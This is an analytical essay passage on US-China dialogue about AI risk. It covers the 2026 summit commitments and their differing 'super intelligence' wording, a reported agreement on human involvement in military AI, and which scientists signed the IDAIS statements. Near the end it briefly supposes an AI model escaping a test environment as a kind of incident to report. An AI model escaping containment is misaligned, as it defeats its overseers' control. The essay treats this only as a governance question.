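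The September meeting in Washington produced the clearest commitments on AI. Both governments said they would hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by or in November, and set up a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts side by side, and they differ mainly in one term. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council wrote "AI" both times.

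Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text does not mention this. An English reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the Americans had agreed to discuss machines far more capable than humans and that the Chinese had avoided the subject. Neither passage defines an incident, and officials would need to agree on a definition before they could use the channel in an emergency.

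The results of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November are much less firm. The leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but did not define it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi asked the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control.

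A day later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go well beyond the nuclear pledge of 2024. But Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks mentioned such an agreement, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that somebody chose the targets the week before. The agreement will remain very weak until one of the governments writes it down.

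### The same few experts?

Critics of the expert dialogues often say that the same few Chinese scientists appear everywhere. The IDAIS signatory lists partly support this. The first four statements carry 43 signatures from 25 people working in mainland China. Six of them signed at least three times and supplied 19 of the signatures: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Yao and Zeng also signed the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* and contributed to the International AI Safety Report.

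The same names recur just as often on the Western side. Bengio, Russell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield each signed all four statements, while Yao is the only person from China who did. The Chinese group has also widened, from four signatories near Oxford to 15 in Shanghai, including two from CAICT.

Repetition matters more on the Chinese side because English-language readers have fewer other sources. Someone who knows Chinese opinion mainly from these statements will read Yao's warnings but probably not Gao Wen's view that human-level AI is a distant possibility. Organisers naturally invite people who already worry about extreme risks, so the statements can't show how common that worry is in China.

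Critics also say that Chinese participants can't speak freely. The dialogues' choice of subjects is consistent with this. The London statement deals with attacks by people acting without a government's authority, and its signatories made no comparable proposals on governments' use of AI for surveillance or repression. But Western scientists may also have preferred this focus, because a statement accusing either government would have been less likely to reach its officials. Either way, the dialogues are a better source on technical dangers than on political ones.

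The participants also cannot bind their governments, though this is as true of Bengio as of Yao. The Chinese signatories may be closer to their government than the Western ones are to theirs, since they include Fu and staff from CAICT. No one from a comparable American body signed any of the first four statements.

Some people on each side suspect the other of using talks to gain time. Remler warns that Beijing could use AI safety this way, with officials talking about shared risks while Chinese companies catch up. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that they expected tighter American controls anyway.

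BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its chip restrictions in 2026, just before the Shenzhen meeting, which doesn't fit the idea that dialogue held the Americans back. Talks could still delay safety measures if governments treated them as a substitute for domestic rules. The London signatories seem to see this danger, since they demanded a legal agreement instead of voluntary promises.

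### Why the participants continue

Ó hÉigeartaigh's main precedent is the Pugwash conferences, at which American and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons throughout the Cold War. He told Gabbott that they kept talking "even when trust and cooperation at a government level seemed very far away". The 2020 paper adds that arms control experts gave both governments a shared understanding of the nuclear problem, and that another international group of experts helped coordinate policies to protect the ozone layer. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union also cooperated to prevent accidental nuclear detonations while they were rivals.

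These cases show that expert talks can help, but they are the successes that people remember. Nuclear warheads are also easier to count than copies of an AI model, and private companies didn't own the warheads. The five researchers wrote that it was unclear how far academic cooperation could influence powerful states and companies.

The case for continuing the meetings is still fairly strong, because they cost little and don't require either side to give up chips, models or export controls. They may also be more useful now that the governments have promised a channel for incidents. Somebody has to decide, in both languages, whether a model that escapes a test environment counts as an incident, how quickly to report it and what technical details to share. Experts who have spent three years drafting bilingual statements about such behaviour could write a first draft of these rules for both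 governments.
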